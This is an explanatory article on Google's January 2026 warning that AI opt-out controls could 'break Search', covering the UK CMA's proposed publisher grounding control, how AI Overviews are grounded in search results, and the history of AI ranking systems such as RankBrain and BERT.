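# Google's January 2026 warning that AI opt-outs could break Search

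## What Google said on 28 January 2026, and what it was answering

On 28 January 2026 Google said that any new controls over how its AI answers use websites' content must "avoid breaking Search" and must not leave people with a "fragmented or confusing experience". It gave the warning in a five-paragraph statement under the name of Ron Eden, its principal for product management. Google was replying to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the United Kingdom's competition regulator, which had proposed the same day that websites should be able to keep their content out of Google's AI answers and still appear in its ordinary search results.

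Google Search shows AI answers in two main places. AI Overviews are summaries on the results page, with links to sources. AI Mode is a conversational mode of Search in which AI writes the whole response. Both draw on other people's published work, and many of those people are unhappy about it. Media outlets in particular complain that the summaries discourage readers from clicking through to the original page, which costs the outlets advertising revenue, according to the news agency AFP's *UK proposes to let websites refuse Google AI search* (2026). The CMA's proposal covers far more than the press, because it uses "publisher" to mean anyone who makes content available on the web, from a national newspaper to the owner of a hobby site.

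Google's *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* is milder than its best-known phrase, the one about breaking Search. It lists the controls websites already have, then says Google is "now exploring updates to our controls" that would let sites "specifically opt out" of the generative AI features in Search. This commits Google to very little, since the statement gives no date or design. Business Insider nevertheless called it a major concession because Google had until then pushed back against such demands, according to the excerpts in Briefly's *Google warns against 'breaking Search,' as pressure mounts over web future*. Google attached two conditions to the offer. New controls must not break Search, and they must be "simple and scalable for website owners", a condition that got less attention. The statement ends by saying Google is "optimistic" that it can find a way to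 give publishers more choice.

In its statement, Google warned that "any new controls" must be designed carefully, because a clumsy one could make Search worse for the people who use it. Google did not explicitly say that separating AI from Search would break Search. That stronger version came from the press. Business Insider wrote in its summary that the search engine "could break" if Google had to adopt strict new controls. The same article reported Google as saying that AI has been core to Search for more than a decade, but this is missing from the statement, where "for years" refers to how long Google has offered controls to publishers. The claim that Search could break needs evidence about how the search engine works, whereas the milder warning only requires Google to show that some possible opt-outs would be badly designed, which is almost certainly true.

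### How Google makes a results page

In its guide for site owners, Google divides Search into three stages: crawling, indexing and serving. During crawling, a program called a crawler downloads text, images and videos from web pages. Google's main crawler is Googlebot. During indexing, Google analyses the downloaded material and stores it in the index, a vast searchable record of pages. Serving begins when somebody types a query.

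Suppose someone searches for how long to boil an egg. Google looks for matching pages in its index rather than reading the web at that moment. It then ranks the pages, deciding which ones to show and in what order. An ordinary result displays a title, a web address and usually a snippet, which is a line or two of text from the page that helps the reader judge whether to click.

AI Overviews appear at the top of the page, above the ordinary results. The news agency AP notes that they appear only for some queries. The summaries include links, and Google (2025) told site owners that AI Overviews show a wider range of sources on the results page. An AI Overview depends on the ordinary search engine because Google retrieves relevant pages from its index and passes material from them to a language model, which writes the summary. According to the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the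 consultation document that sets out the proposal, Google told the regulator that it trains these models to follow closely the snippets and links that a query returns.

This use of retrieved pages at the time of a query is called grounding. *Google 'exploring updates' to let publishers opt out of AI Overviews* (Tobitt, 2026), published by the trade site Press Gazette, quotes Google's definition: "the ability to connect model output to verifiable sources of information". Grounding differs from training, in which a developer adjusts a model's internal parameters on large amounts of data before anyone uses it. Google trains its Gemini family of models this way, and the models behind AI Overviews derive from that family. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a narrower job, such as a task within Search. A web page about eggs could be used at all three stages. It might have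 been in Gemini's training data, it might have helped to fine-tune a model for Search, and Google might give it to the model when someone asks the egg question.

Googlebot collects publishers' pages for the ordinary search listings and for the AI search features (AI Overviews, AI Mode and any other Search feature that generates answers). The same crawler also collects pages for AI products outside Search, such as the Gemini assistant, and for developing the models that power them. A site that allows Googlebot for one of these purposes allows it for the others, unless Google provides another setting and the site uses it.

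### What gives the CMA power over Google Search

The CMA's authority comes from the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which lets it give a firm "strategic market status" in a particular digital activity if the firm has substantial and entrenched market power there and a position of strategic significance. Only firms with turnover of more than £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide are eligible. The CMA opened its first investigation under the new regime, into Google's search business, on 14 January 2025 and designated the company on 10 October 2025, according to the CMA's case page for *Google's general search and search advertising services*.

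Most of the evidence pointed to Google having market power. Among traditional search engines, Google has handled more than 90% of UK searches for at least 15 years, according to the CMA's *Google's general search services* (2026), which introduces the January proposals. Google also controls the Android operating system and the Chrome browser, and it pays Apple large sums to be the default search engine on Apple's devices. The CMA expects Google's strong position to last at least another five years. AI assistants could threaten it, but the CMA thought how people would use them was too uncertain to change that view.

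Strategic market status allows the CMA to impose "conduct requirements", which are binding rules for the designated activity. The status is not a finding of wrongdoing, and on its own it does not oblige Google to change anything. Each requirement must serve fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. It must also be proportionate, which means that it has to work, that it must be no more onerous than its aim requires, and that its disadvantages must not outweigh that aim. The CMA has to consult the public before imposing one. A phrase like "breaking Search" therefore carries legal as well as rhetorical weight in Britain, because if an opt-out would damage the search engine for its users, the CMA has to count that damage against the rule.

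The four documents published on 28 January were the first draft requirements under the regime, and the CMA took comments on them until 25 February. One would require Google to show that it ranks results fairly, one would make it easier for people to switch search engines, and one would ensure that users can move their search data elsewhere. Eden's statement dealt with the fourth, on publishers.

The CMA's case for that one starts from publishers' dependence on Google. In data from a set of news and press publishers, Google Search and Google's Discover feed together supplied 37% of online referrals, more than all other outside sources combined. The CMA reasoned that publishers therefore have "no realistic option" but to let Googlebot crawl their sites. Google can then use the same content for AI answers on terms that no rival could obtain. Publishers long got clicks in return for being crawled,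 but AI Overviews have changed that exchange. The CMA had unusually good evidence of this from a randomised experiment by Google itself. For queries that would trigger an AI Overview, publishers' sites got fewer clicks when Google showed the Overview than when it did not. The CMA removed the size of the fall from the published version as confidential.

### The controls that already existed

Google correctly said in its statement that publishers already had a range of controls. But most publishers wanted to keep a page in the ordinary results, with its preview, while keeping it out of AI Overviews, and none of the controls allowed that.

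The bluntest control is noindex, a tag that a publisher puts in a page's code to keep it out of Google's index. Google cannot use an unindexed page to ground an AI Overview or show it in ordinary results, so a publisher that depends on search traffic must give up that traffic to stay out of the summaries.

The nosnippet tag is less drastic. It leaves the page's link in the ordinary results but removes the text preview. Google told the CMA that Search also does not use pages with this tag to create AI Overviews or display alongside them. A related attribute, data-nosnippet, does the same for a chosen part of a page. The drawback is that publishers cannot keep text out of AI Overviews this way without also hiding it from people deciding which result to click.

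Google-Extended is newer, and its name can be misleading. Publishers set it in robots.txt, a text file in a site's root directory that gives instructions to crawlers. It keeps the site's content out of the training of future Gemini models, and out of grounding in products outside Search, such as the Gemini assistant. It has no effect on AI Overviews or AI Mode, which are part of Search. Google says it does not use the setting as a ranking signal. Several publishers told the CMA that they were unsure exactly which products Google-Extended covered.

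The table shows the gap, with the CMA's proposed control in the last row.

| Setting | Link in ordinary results | Text preview in ordinary results | Page can ground AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| No setting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| noindex | No | No | No |
| nosnippet | Yes | No | No |
| Google-Extended | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proposed grounding control | Yes | Yes | No |

*AI features and your website*, Google's guidance for site owners, says that the control over Googlebot's access applies to Search as a whole because AI is "built into Search and integral to how Search functions". On this view, a site is either in Search, including its AI features, or out of it, though site owners can use preview tags to limit what Google shows.

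Whether nosnippet was a good alternative depends on how much traffic previews bring to publishers, and the CMA's figure for that came from Google. In February 2019 Kent Walker, the company's senior vice president of global affairs, argued against a draft European copyright law in Google's *Now is the time to fix the EU copyright directive*. Article 11 of the draft would have limited how much of a news article a search engine or news aggregator could show. Google had run an experiment to support its case. According to The Next Web (2019), it tested results that showed only web addresses and very short fragments of headlines, with no preview images. It also tested a more moderate version that kept the publication title, the web address and video thumbnails. Search Engine Land reported that even the moderate version reduced traffic to news publishers by 45%.

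The CMA considered that display "broadly in line" with what users see when a publisher applies nosnippet, and concluded that the tag gave no real choice to anyone who depended on search traffic. The 45% figure is a rough guide to the size of the penalty, not a forecast for any particular website. It dates from before generative AI appeared in Search, it covers only news sites, and Google published it to influence legislation. The experiment also seems to have cut back the results of news publishers in general, and a single site that hides its preview while its competitors keep theirs could plausibly lose more. Google is poorly placed to dispute this, though, because it used the same figure in 2019 to argue that publishers need their previews.

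### What the CMA proposed

The draft rule's main requirement is the grounding control in the table's last row. Google would have to give publishers an effective way to keep content that it crawled for Search from grounding AI Overviews, AI Mode and similar features. The CMA wanted the control to work for single pages and for directories, including an entire site. A newspaper might accept summaries of most of its articles but want to exclude those that readers stop clicking on once they have seen a summary, or those where a garbled summary would most damage its reputation. The CMA also wanted to define the covered services by function, so that the control would apply to any service that produces a substantial amount of generated text from publishers' content in response to queries, including new features under new names.

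For AI products outside Search, the CMA was mostly satisfied with what Google-Extended was supposed to do. It asked Google to make sure that the setting covered both training and grounding in those products, and to publish a clear explanation of its scope, including the exceptions. Google's strategic market status does not cover the Gemini assistant, but the draft rule does, because it applies to content that Google collected through its search crawler.

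Much of the draft is meant to stop Google from penalising publishers that opt out. Google could not keep or introduce ranking signals meant to demote opted-out content. Nor could it display that content differently in ordinary results, so a site that left AI Overviews would keep its snippets. Google also could not get round an opt-out by, for example, paying another company to crawl the site, although it could still use open datasets whose makers had obtained the content legally. The ban on demotion covers only intentional demotion, and the CMA's explanatory notes accept that Google may be unable to control every "second order" effect of the opt-out on its ranking system. A publisher that dropped in the results after opting out might find it hard to tell whether Google had demoted it intentionally.

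The remaining duties concern information. At the time, Search Console, Google's reporting tool for site owners, combined clicks from AI features with all other Search clicks. A publisher could not see how often its pages appeared in AI Overviews or how many readers came from them, so it could not work out what it would lose by opting out. The draft would require Google to provide separate figures for AI features, covering appearances, clicks and the ratio between them. Google would also have to take reasonable steps to credit sources accurately in AI answers, give users a clear route to any page that had contributed significantly, and explain publicly how it did so.

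The CMA's proposal did not include payment. The CMA described the controls as a precondition for dealing with publishers' wider difficulty in negotiating reasonable terms with Google, and left those terms for later. The News Media Association, which represents national and regional news publishers in the UK, welcomed the opt-out but also wanted a duty on Google to negotiate payment, and separate crawlers for Search and for AI products. Tim Cowen, co-founder of the campaign group Movement for an Open Web, told Tobitt that opting out would not bring back the traffic that AI Overviews had already taken, and would only deprive publishers of the "meagre crumbs" that the summaries still sent them. The CMA's *Publisher CR final decision* made a version of the proposal binding in June 2026.

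Google had been more specific with the regulator than it was in public. The CMA consultation document summarises Google's submissions, in which the company said it was technically feasible to build a control that kept a publisher's content from being used to ground AI answers in Search. Google objected instead to an opt-out from fine-tuning. It uses fine-tuned models for several tasks in Search, including interpreting queries and ranking pages, and it argued that withholding a site's content from them could cause the search engine to rank that site wrongly. The CMA's draft did not ask for a fine-tuning opt-out within Search. So when Eden warned against breaking Search, Google had already told the CMA that it could build the new control proposed for AI Overviews.

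## What "separating AI from Search" and "breaking" it can mean

Google's *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements* (25 February 2026) calls the proposed grounding control "achievable". In the same paragraph, it calls two other ideas, separate crawlers and a fine-tuning control for AI search features, "unworkable". All three would separate AI from Search in some way, so whether separation could break Search depends on the kind of separation and on what "breaking" means.

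Suppose a local newspaper finds out why the council is closing the town's swimming pool. When somebody searches for the closure, the newspaper wants its headline and preview to appear in the ordinary results, because those bring readers to its site, but it doesn't want an AI Overview at the top of the page to reveal what it found. The existing nosnippet tag would keep the article out of the Overview, but it would also remove the preview from the ordinary results.

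### Four kinds of separation

The grounding control that the CMA proposed in January comes closest to what the newspaper wants. Google would keep the ordinary results as they are and leave the article out of only the material it gives to the model writing the Overview. The Overview might then use the council's press release instead, or Google might not show an Overview. The control covers the newspaper's text but not the facts in it, so if another site has repeated the story, the Overview could still explain why the pool is closing.

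Publishers asked for several variations on this control, which the CMA summarised in its June decision. Some wanted a separate choice for each feature, so that a site could stay in AI Overviews but leave AI Mode. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, and the Professional Publishers Association feared that a single switch would let Google bundle the two, since publishers might feel they had to be in AI Overviews. The CMA thought that more switches would make the controls too complicated. A few respondents, including DMG Media, wanted to require Google to get a publisher's explicit consent before using its content for generative AI. Sites whose owners did nothing would then be left out of AI answers, which would probably leave far more gaps in them than an opt-out would.

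A training control would keep the newspaper's text out of the training and fine-tuning of models. This would protect the newspaper's archive. Otherwise, a model trained on years of its coverage might be able to answer a question about the swimming pool's history without retrieving any articles. On its own, the control would do nothing for the pool story that the newspaper published this morning. No model has learned from that article, and Google could still retrieve it and give it to a model when somebody searches.

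Many respondents, including the Financial Times, Guardian Media Group and the reviews site Yelp, wanted the CMA to extend its draft to fine-tuning within Search. They worried that Google could use fine-tuning to get round a grounding opt-out. The News Media Association added that Google might need grounding less as it fine-tuned its models more often, which would make the grounding opt-out less valuable. The CMA agreed to the extension, and its *Publisher CR Notice*, the text of the final rule, defines AI search features to include "the models used to generate responses in them".

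With crawler separation, the newspaper's choice would take effect when Google fetches the page. The newspaper would allow Google's search crawler and block its AI crawler. The CMA's *Consultation* (2026), the document behind the January proposal, considered a version with three crawlers: one for the search index, one for training and fine-tuning, and one for grounding. The newspaper could then block the grounding crawler and still allow the training crawler to access its archive.

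Somebody searching for the pool would see much the same page under crawler separation as under a grounding control, but the newspaper would have to take less on trust. With a grounding control, Google holds the article and promises not to use it for AI answers. With separate crawlers, the newspaper can refuse the AI crawler itself and check its own server records to see which crawler has visited. But Google would still hold the copy its search crawler fetched, and the CMA pointed out that it would need other rules to stop Google from recombining the data. The newspaper would therefore still have to trust Google to some extent, although supporters of crawler separation sometimes suggest otherwise.

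The BBC, Guardian Media Group and Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other sites, were among the many respondents who told the CMA that its proposed controls were not an effective substitute for crawler separation. Shaping Competition in the Digital Age, a group of academics, reported that several participants at a CMA roundtable in February also wanted Google to separate its crawlers. The News Media Association had called for separate crawlers in January, but in its formal response it asked the CMA to move quickly to separation if the controls failed. Microsoft, which runs the rival search engine Bing, was one of two respondents who called crawler separation disproportionate.

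The most drastic separation would be a Google Search with no AI in its answers or its ranking. No individual site would choose this, because it would change Search for everyone. The newspaper would have no AI Overview above its headline, as it wanted. But Google would have to rank pages without the models it now uses, so the newspaper could move up or down in the results. Sites that were happy to appear in AI Overviews would no longer be able to.

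The CMA did not propose a Search without AI, and its summaries of the responses on controls and crawlers mention nobody who asked for one. The closest request came from a large publisher that withheld its name. In *Feedback on Publisher Conduct Requirements on Google's general search services* (2026), it asked Google to use separate crawlers, run separate instances of its models for ranking and for AI answers, and commit to not making AI Mode the default. The publisher feared that Google would replace Search with AI, and it wanted the regulator to preserve the list of links. Its requests would leave AI in the ranking system and AI Overviews on the results page, so an argument that Search cannot function without AI would not answer them.

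### Three senses of "break"

In the most literal sense, Search would break if it stopped returning results or returned them too slowly to be useful. Google came closest to predicting this when it wrote in its February response that crawler separation would bring "major disruption to Search and Search users". Even there, it complained about cost, extra crawling and engineers having to rebuild existing features, and did not predict that Search would fail.

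Search could also keep working but give everyone worse results. Google raised a narrower version of this concern when it objected to a fine-tuning control, saying Search might misrank the sites that used it. In the example, the newspaper would suffer first, along with anyone who would have found its article useful. A search about boiling eggs would be unaffected. Search in general would get worse only if many sites opted out, or if the models also became worse at judging other sites' pages.

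Finally, the experience could become uneven, with a source present in one part of the results page and missing from another. The newspaper's article would appear among the links but have no part in the summary above them. This sense best fits Google's January statement, which warned against breaking Search "in a way that leads to" a fragmented or confusing experience. In February, Google said that one design, page-level controls, might lead to "a fragmented and inconsistent user experience".

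With a page-level control, the newspaper could withhold its swimming pool investigation and leave its football reports available. An Overview might then cite the newspaper in response to a question about last night's match, but would not cite it in response to one about the pool. Google gave no example of how this would confuse people. Most people would have no way to know that the newspaper had opted out, and might not notice anything missing.

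### The warning as an argument

The January statement does not set out Google's reasoning step by step. Read alongside the company's guide for site owners and its February response, it suggests an argument like this:

1. AI is an integral part of Search.
2. A control that withholds content from AI therefore affects Search as a whole.
3. This makes Search fragmented or confusing for the people who use it.
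4. New controls must therefore be limited.

The first premise is ambiguous because "AI" could mean the models that help rank pages or the ones that write answers. Search could need AI to rank results without needing AI Overviews above them. UK users had no AI Overviews until September 2024. Google told the CMA that Search is "an integrated product and not merely a collection of separable features", but it was arguing against having to give publishers separate figures for each feature. That argument has little bearing on whether Google can leave one newspaper's article out of a summary.

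Even if the first premise is true, the second does not necessarily follow. Two parts of a system can share an index, a crawler or a model without every change to one harming the other. Google already allows one such change through the nosnippet tag. The inference is more plausible for a fine-tuning control, since the same model might do both jobs. However, the News Media Association doubted that Google would need to duplicate its models to separate the two.

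The problem with the third premise is that an opt-out is meant to create some unevenness. If the grounding control works, the newspaper's article will appear among the links but not in the summary. To show that this breaks anything, Google would need evidence that it confuses people or makes it harder for them to find what they want. Google could collect that evidence, because it already runs randomised experiments on AI Overviews. It would have to test opt-outs at different scales, since people may not miss one local newspaper, but losing every national newspaper could make news summaries noticeably worse. The complaint about unevenness does not apply to a version of Search without AI, because there would be no summary for a source to be missing from. Google would have to argue instead that the results were worse.

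For each kind of separation, the table lists findings that would support the first three premises, one for each premise. The opposite finding would count against that premise.

| Kind of separation | AI is integral to Search | Withholding content affects Search as a whole | People find the result fragmented or confusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding control | Google cannot leave out one site's pages when it passes material to the model that writes answers | Sites that opt out fall in the ordinary results, compared with similar sites that stay in | In a trial, people find less of what they want when summaries omit the sites that opted out |
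| Training control, including fine-tuning | The same models rank pages and write answers, and Google cannot practically split them | Models that have not learned from a site's text rank that site, or other sites, less accurately | People rate the resulting lists as less relevant or less consistent |
| Crawler separation | Ordinary results and AI answers cannot work from separately collected pages | The ordinary index becomes smaller or less up to date | Links and summaries often reflect different versions of the same article |
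| Search without AI | Ranking gets much worse when Google switches off its AI models | True by definition, since the change applies to all of Search | People struggle more with a plain list of links than with the present page |

A control can do some harm and still be worth having, so evidence of harm is not enough to conclude that controls must be limited. It is also unclear which limits would help. If Google offered only a site-wide opt-out, the newspaper would have to withdraw its football reports to protect its swimming pool investigation, and AI Overviews would lose more of its work than under a page-level control. Other publishers might decide that they would lose too much by withdrawing their whole site and stay in, which would leave fewer gaps in AI Overviews. The CMA expected page-level controls to make opting out practical for a wider range of publishers. Finding out which design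 would fragment Search more would require counting the pages that publishers withheld under each.

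## How long AI has been part of Search, and what follows from that

Business Insider reported in January 2026 that Google had described AI as core to Search for more than a decade. Google had made a similar claim in October 2023, soon after introducing the Google-Extended setting. Publishers could not use that setting to stay out of the Search Generative Experience, the experiment that became AI Overviews. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google-Extended Robots Directive Does Not Work For Search Generative Experience* (2023) quotes a Google spokesperson explaining that AI was "built into Search, not bolted on". The spokesperson said the company had used AI and large language models in Search "for many years" to improve results and to offer new ways of searching, such as searching from a picture with Lens.

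Google used this history to explain why publishers had no separate control. It repeated the reasoning in its guide for site owners. In May 2025, Search Engine Roundtable covered the guide's release in *New Google Docs On Using AI Generative Content & AI Search Features*. Google later dropped the argument. In a newer guide, *Optimizing your website for generative AI features on Google Search*, it refers site owners to a setting that covers only the AI features.

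AI has a long history in Search, but whether that is a reason to deny sites a separate control depends on what the older systems do with a page.

### The AI that ranks pages

In its early days, Google Search looked for pages that contained the same words as the query. Someone who typed "pziza" would find only pages with the same mistake, according to Google's *How AI powers great search results*, published in early 2022. Engineers then wrote rules to catch common misspellings. In 2015 Google added RankBrain, the first system in Search to use deep learning, a technique in which layered networks learn patterns from many examples. RankBrain relates the words in a query to concepts. If someone asks for the title of the consumer at the highest level of a food chain, it can connect the question with apex predators rather than shoppers. Google uses these connections to help rank the top results.

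Neural matching followed in 2018. It works at an earlier stage, when Google searches its index for pages that might be relevant. It compares the broad meaning of the whole query with that of a page, so a page can become a candidate without containing the searcher's exact words. Google's example is the confusing query "insights how to manage a green", which is about managing people with a "green" personality type.

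BERT, which Google launched in Search in 2019, interprets words in sequence and takes small ones into account. In "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy", the word "for" shows that the searcher wants to collect another person's medicine. Before BERT, Google mostly returned pages about how to fill a prescription. By early 2022, Google was using BERT in almost every English query, both to find candidate pages and to rank them.

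The fourth system, the Multitask Unified Model or MUM, can write text as well as interpret it. Nayak (2021), then the Google vice president in charge of Search, announced that it covered 75 languages and that, like BERT, it used the Transformer network design. But in early 2022 Google was not using MUM to rank results. Danny Sullivan, Google's public liaison for Search, told Search Engine Land that Google used it only to handle the names of COVID vaccines and to suggest related topics in video results. Search Engine Journal reported that Google later planned to use it to recognise searches by people in personal crisis.

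Most of this account comes from Google's own publicity, but Nayak also testified about the ranking systems in the US Justice Department's antitrust trial. According to Search Engine Land's *How Google Search uses AI*, he said that the DeepRank system is essentially BERT used for ranking, and that it had replaced much of RankBrain. His testimony supports Google's claim that learned models are central to ranking. It also means Google can replace a major ranking model while Search keeps running.

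The reported "more than a decade" is therefore accurate, though only just, if Google was counting from RankBrain.

### Ranking a page and writing from it

A ranking model produces a score that estimates how well a page fits a query. Google combines the output of many systems to order the pages. The reader sees a title and a preview, and has to open the page to get the rest. A generative model takes the query and text from several pages and produces new sentences. The reader may then learn what the pages say without opening any of them, which is why publishers care about this use of their work and rarely complain about the use of BERT in ranking.

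The two kinds of model are related, since BERT belongs to the type of AI that made AI Overviews possible, as Search Engine Land notes. But knowing a model's type doesn't help much in predicting how it will affect publishers. MUM, for example, could generate text from the start, but Google first used it to recognize different names for vaccines.

Suppose Google's ranking systems give the local newspaper's swimming pool story a score of 0.9, the council's press release 0.7 and a resident's blog 0.4. (The numbers are invented, and real ranking is far more complicated.) Google lists the pages in that order and passes text from all three to the model that writes the AI Overview. If the newspaper opts out of AI answers, the model gets only the press release and the blog. The scores don't have to change, so the newspaper can stay at the top of the list. If Google switches off its ranking models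 instead, it loses the scores. The list gets worse, and so does the summary, because Google is worse at choosing pages for the model.

The summary depends on the ranking, but not the other way around. According to Google's newer guide, though, the generative model can also run further searches of its own, a technique called query fan-out. Someone who asks how to fix a weedy lawn might set off a search for the best herbicides and another for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. These searches add to the load on the ranking systems, but their purpose is to collect material for the AI answer.

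Google already leaves some retrieved pages out of its answers. In its February response to the CMA, Google gave the example of someone asking for the population of London. The system may retrieve pages about both the British capital and London in Canada, then disregard the Canadian ones. An opt-out would give it another reason to disregard a page. This could hurt the answer more than leaving out pages about the wrong city, because the page a publisher withholds may be the best one available.

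### What the history supports

Judging by Google's history, removing all AI from Search would almost certainly make it worse for everyone. Google says about 15% of each day's queries are entirely new, and a system that can only match words or follow rules for familiar mistakes will struggle with many of them. Google also said that its BERT language model had cut "unexpected shocking results" by 30% in a year, according to Search Engine Journal.

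Removing AI from Search would probably lead to poor rankings, but Search would still work. By the CMA's figures, Google already had more than 90% of UK searches on traditional search engines several years before RankBrain existed. Google also keeps older systems running alongside newer ones. But the web and people's expectations have changed since then, so the old market share doesn't guarantee that people would accept the old search engine now.

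The history is much weaker evidence against letting a site opt out of AI answers. Google tested the Search Generative Experience in 2023 and launched AI Overviews in 2024. British users got AI Overviews that September, after about nine years with a search engine that used deep learning to rank pages without putting AI Overviews above them. AI Mode followed in July 2025. Google told the CMA that AI Overviews still appear for only a minority of queries, so it ranks links without one for most searches.

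In the same response, Google argued that AI Overviews and AI Mode were too new to have caused a decline in publishers' traffic that had lasted more than a decade. This is consistent with saying that AI has been part of Search for a decade, but only if using AI to rank results is different from using it to answer queries. How long Google has used AI for ranking therefore doesn't settle what publishers should be able to do about AI answers.

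The opt-out that Google built in 2026 separates generative AI from the older kind of AI in Search. Its help page, *Search generative AI control*, explains that Google cannot use an excluded site's content to generate AI responses but may still use it to help Search understand the language of queries and web pages.

### Search as an integrated product

Google has a better argument than the age of its ranking models, which is that Search could now be so tightly integrated that removing one part would damage the others. When Google called Search "an integrated product" in February, it explained that features compete for space on the results page and that it constantly adds and removes them, so a change to one can affect how people use the rest. Google also pointed out that the regulator had treated AI Overviews and AI Mode as parts of Google Search when it designated the company.

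Google later claimed, more specifically, that AI Overviews and AI Mode were increasingly operating as "a unified experience" because people could move from one to the other without losing the context of their query. The CMA records this as an argument against reporting clicks separately for each feature, and it is quite persuasive on that point. If someone reads an Overview, continues into AI Mode and then clicks on a newspaper's link, it is hard to say which feature led to the visit.

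Google describes AI Overviews and AI Mode as merging, which is also a reasonable argument against giving publishers a separate switch for each. It is a much weaker argument that a site cannot leave both, because these are the two features that write answers, and a single control over all generated answers fits that design well. The CMA ended up with something close to this, since it required neither separate switches nor separate figures for the two features. Google also told site owners in its 2025 guide that the two might use different models and techniques, which is a further reason not to read too much into the merger.

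Auer and Oliveira Neto (2026) made the most developed outside case for integration in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, a submission to the CMA from a research centre generally sceptical of intervention in digital markets. They argued that maps, information panels and AI summaries save people time by answering a question on the results page, and that a regulator who mistakenly blocks such a feature may do lasting damage because the firm will invest elsewhere. They also shared Google's concern that opt-outs would fragment the results.

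Auer and Oliveira Neto pointed to the European Union as a precedent, because Google removed clickable maps and some other integrated features from its results there to comply with the Digital Markets Act. They cited reports of a slower and more fragmented experience, but their source is Auer's own testimony to a US congressional subcommittee. The comparison is also loose, because European users lost the clickable map altogether, whereas under the British proposal everyone would keep AI Overviews, with some sources missing from them.

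### When the firm chose the integration

Google decided in stages how closely to join its AI answers to the rest of Search. In October 2023 the spokesperson who said that AI was not bolted on also called the Search Generative Experience "a Search experiment", and a company presumably expects to be able to end an experiment. Google also seems to have considered more than one way of handling publishers' objections. Briefly's *Google Had Six Options For Publishers Controlling AI* quotes a list of possible approaches. One was to add no controls. Another was to add none but to say publicly that nosnippet, which Google had been presenting as a setting for display only, also limited grounding. A third would have let publishers keep parts of their content out of the index. The list is poor evidence of what Google could easily have built, but it suggests that the company saw publishers' lack of control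 partly as a matter of policy.

Google kept adding AI to Search while the CMA was deciding what to do. On 19 May 2026, about two weeks before the final rule, Google announced changes to Search. According to the CMA, these gave prominence to updated AI search features and introduced more AI technology, including agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. By early June, AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode more than one billion, according to Google figures reported by The Decoder. A badly designed opt-out control could now inconvenience far more people than in 2023.

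Google had an ordinary commercial motive for deepening the integration, since people were taking their questions to AI assistants. In its February response, Google noted that ChatGPT had reached about 800 million weekly users in 2025. Nothing here shows that Google did it to frustrate the regulator. But the effect on a regulator can be the same, because each new connection between AI and the rest of Search gives Google another reason to say that separating them would be disruptive.

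A landlord who wires two flats to a single electricity meter might later object to separate bills because rewiring would cut off the power for a day. That disruption should count, since the tenants would lose power no matter who chose the wiring. But if the objection always succeeded, landlords would have a good reason to wire every building that way.

The CMA has to count harm to Search users against a rule, and it should, because people who rely on AI Overviews did not design them. Google deserves less sympathy for the work of undoing its own design, especially anything it built after January 2026, when it knew what the CMA was proposing. That work may be considerable. PPC Land reported that a senior Google executive told a London conference on 11 February that the opt-out was a "huge engineering project", because Google had to keep pages out of AI answers while still indexing and ranking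 them. Two weeks later Google told the CMA that the grounding control was achievable.

The law also prevents integration from being a complete defence. One of the powers behind the rule allows the CMA to stop a designated firm from requiring or encouraging people to use one of its products alongside another. The CMA applied this power to publishers who had to accept Google's generative AI to appear in its traditional search engine. The rule was meant to address that tie, so Google could not defend itself just by pointing out that the tie existed. It could still argue that a particular way of loosening the tie would harm users, but it would need evidence.

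In its notes on the final rule, the CMA says Google should extend the controls to new generative AI services and features during development as well as at release. It gives the reason that Google may use publishers' content to train a feature before anyone can see it. The requirement should also make it harder for Google to build a feature that sites can't opt out of, and then object that adding an opt-out would mean taking the feature apart.

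## Leaving a website out of AI answers

Google can leave a website out of an AI Overview by not giving the site's pages to the model that writes the overview. This is simple in principle, but it is harder to do reliably across an index of hundreds of billions of pages, and to handle queries where a good answer depended on a page the model no longer receives.

### From a query to an AI Overview

If somebody asks Google why the town's swimming pool is closing and where else they can swim, it may search separately for the reason and for nearby pools, a technique called query fan-out. Google then passes text from the pages it finds to a custom version of its Gemini model and shows the model's answer with links to supporting pages.

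Elizabeth Reid, the head of Google Search, testified in the US government's antitrust case against Google that an Overview appears when Google thinks it is "both high quality information and a net add to the page". Judge Amit Mehta cited her testimony in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), which set out how Google must change its conduct after losing the case.

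The model needs the retrieved pages because its training data doesn't include recent news. Mehta gave the example of a model whose training data ended in October 2024, which could not answer a question about Taylor Swift's engagement in 2025. Retraining a model takes weeks or months, and a model without the right information may generate a plausible but false answer. Grounding reduces both problems but makes the answer depend heavily on the search results. A Microsoft witness told the court that AI products treat these results as fact, so poor results lead directly to poor answers.

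An opt-out filter therefore belongs between retrieval and writing. When Googlebot fetches a page, it can read the publisher's instruction, and Google can store a mark for that page in its index. Ordinary results ignore the mark, while the system that gathers material for the model checks it and leaves the page out. This check has to cover every search the query sets off, because an article dropped from the search about the closure might come back in the search about nearby pools.

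Filtering any later would defeat the purpose. If Google removed the local newspaper only when it attached the links, the model would already have processed the article. The Overview could still include the article's information, and the newspaper would no longer be credited.

Google would also have to decide whether to give the model fewer pages or replace the missing ones with the next eligible pages. Replacing them would keep the amount of material the same, but the new pages would be lower-ranked.

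Guardian Media Group's *GMG response* to the CMA's consultation describes a practice in which an AI system saves a copy of its search index, perhaps once a day, and uses it to ground many answers. The group raised this because it could distort the figures on how often AI answers use an article, and gave no evidence of how far Google relies on such copies. If Google does work this way, an opt-out must also apply to the saved copy, or answers could keep using the article for hours after its publisher withdrew it.

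### What the American court found about retrieval

Mehta found in his opinion that Google grounds "its Gemini models" with a proprietary technology called FastSearch, which uses a set of ranking signals called RankEmbed to produce a short, ranked list of web results. FastSearch is quicker than ordinary Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but its results are of lower quality than the fully ranked ones.

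Search Engine Journal took this to mean that AI Overviews get their pages from FastSearch instead of ordinary Search. That may be right, since AI Overviews run on a Gemini-based model, but Mehta did not say so. After introducing FastSearch, he discussed its use in Vertex AI, a Google Cloud service, and the Gemini app, both outside Search. When he described AI Overviews by name, he quoted a witness who said they "take the search results that come back" and use a language model to summarise them.

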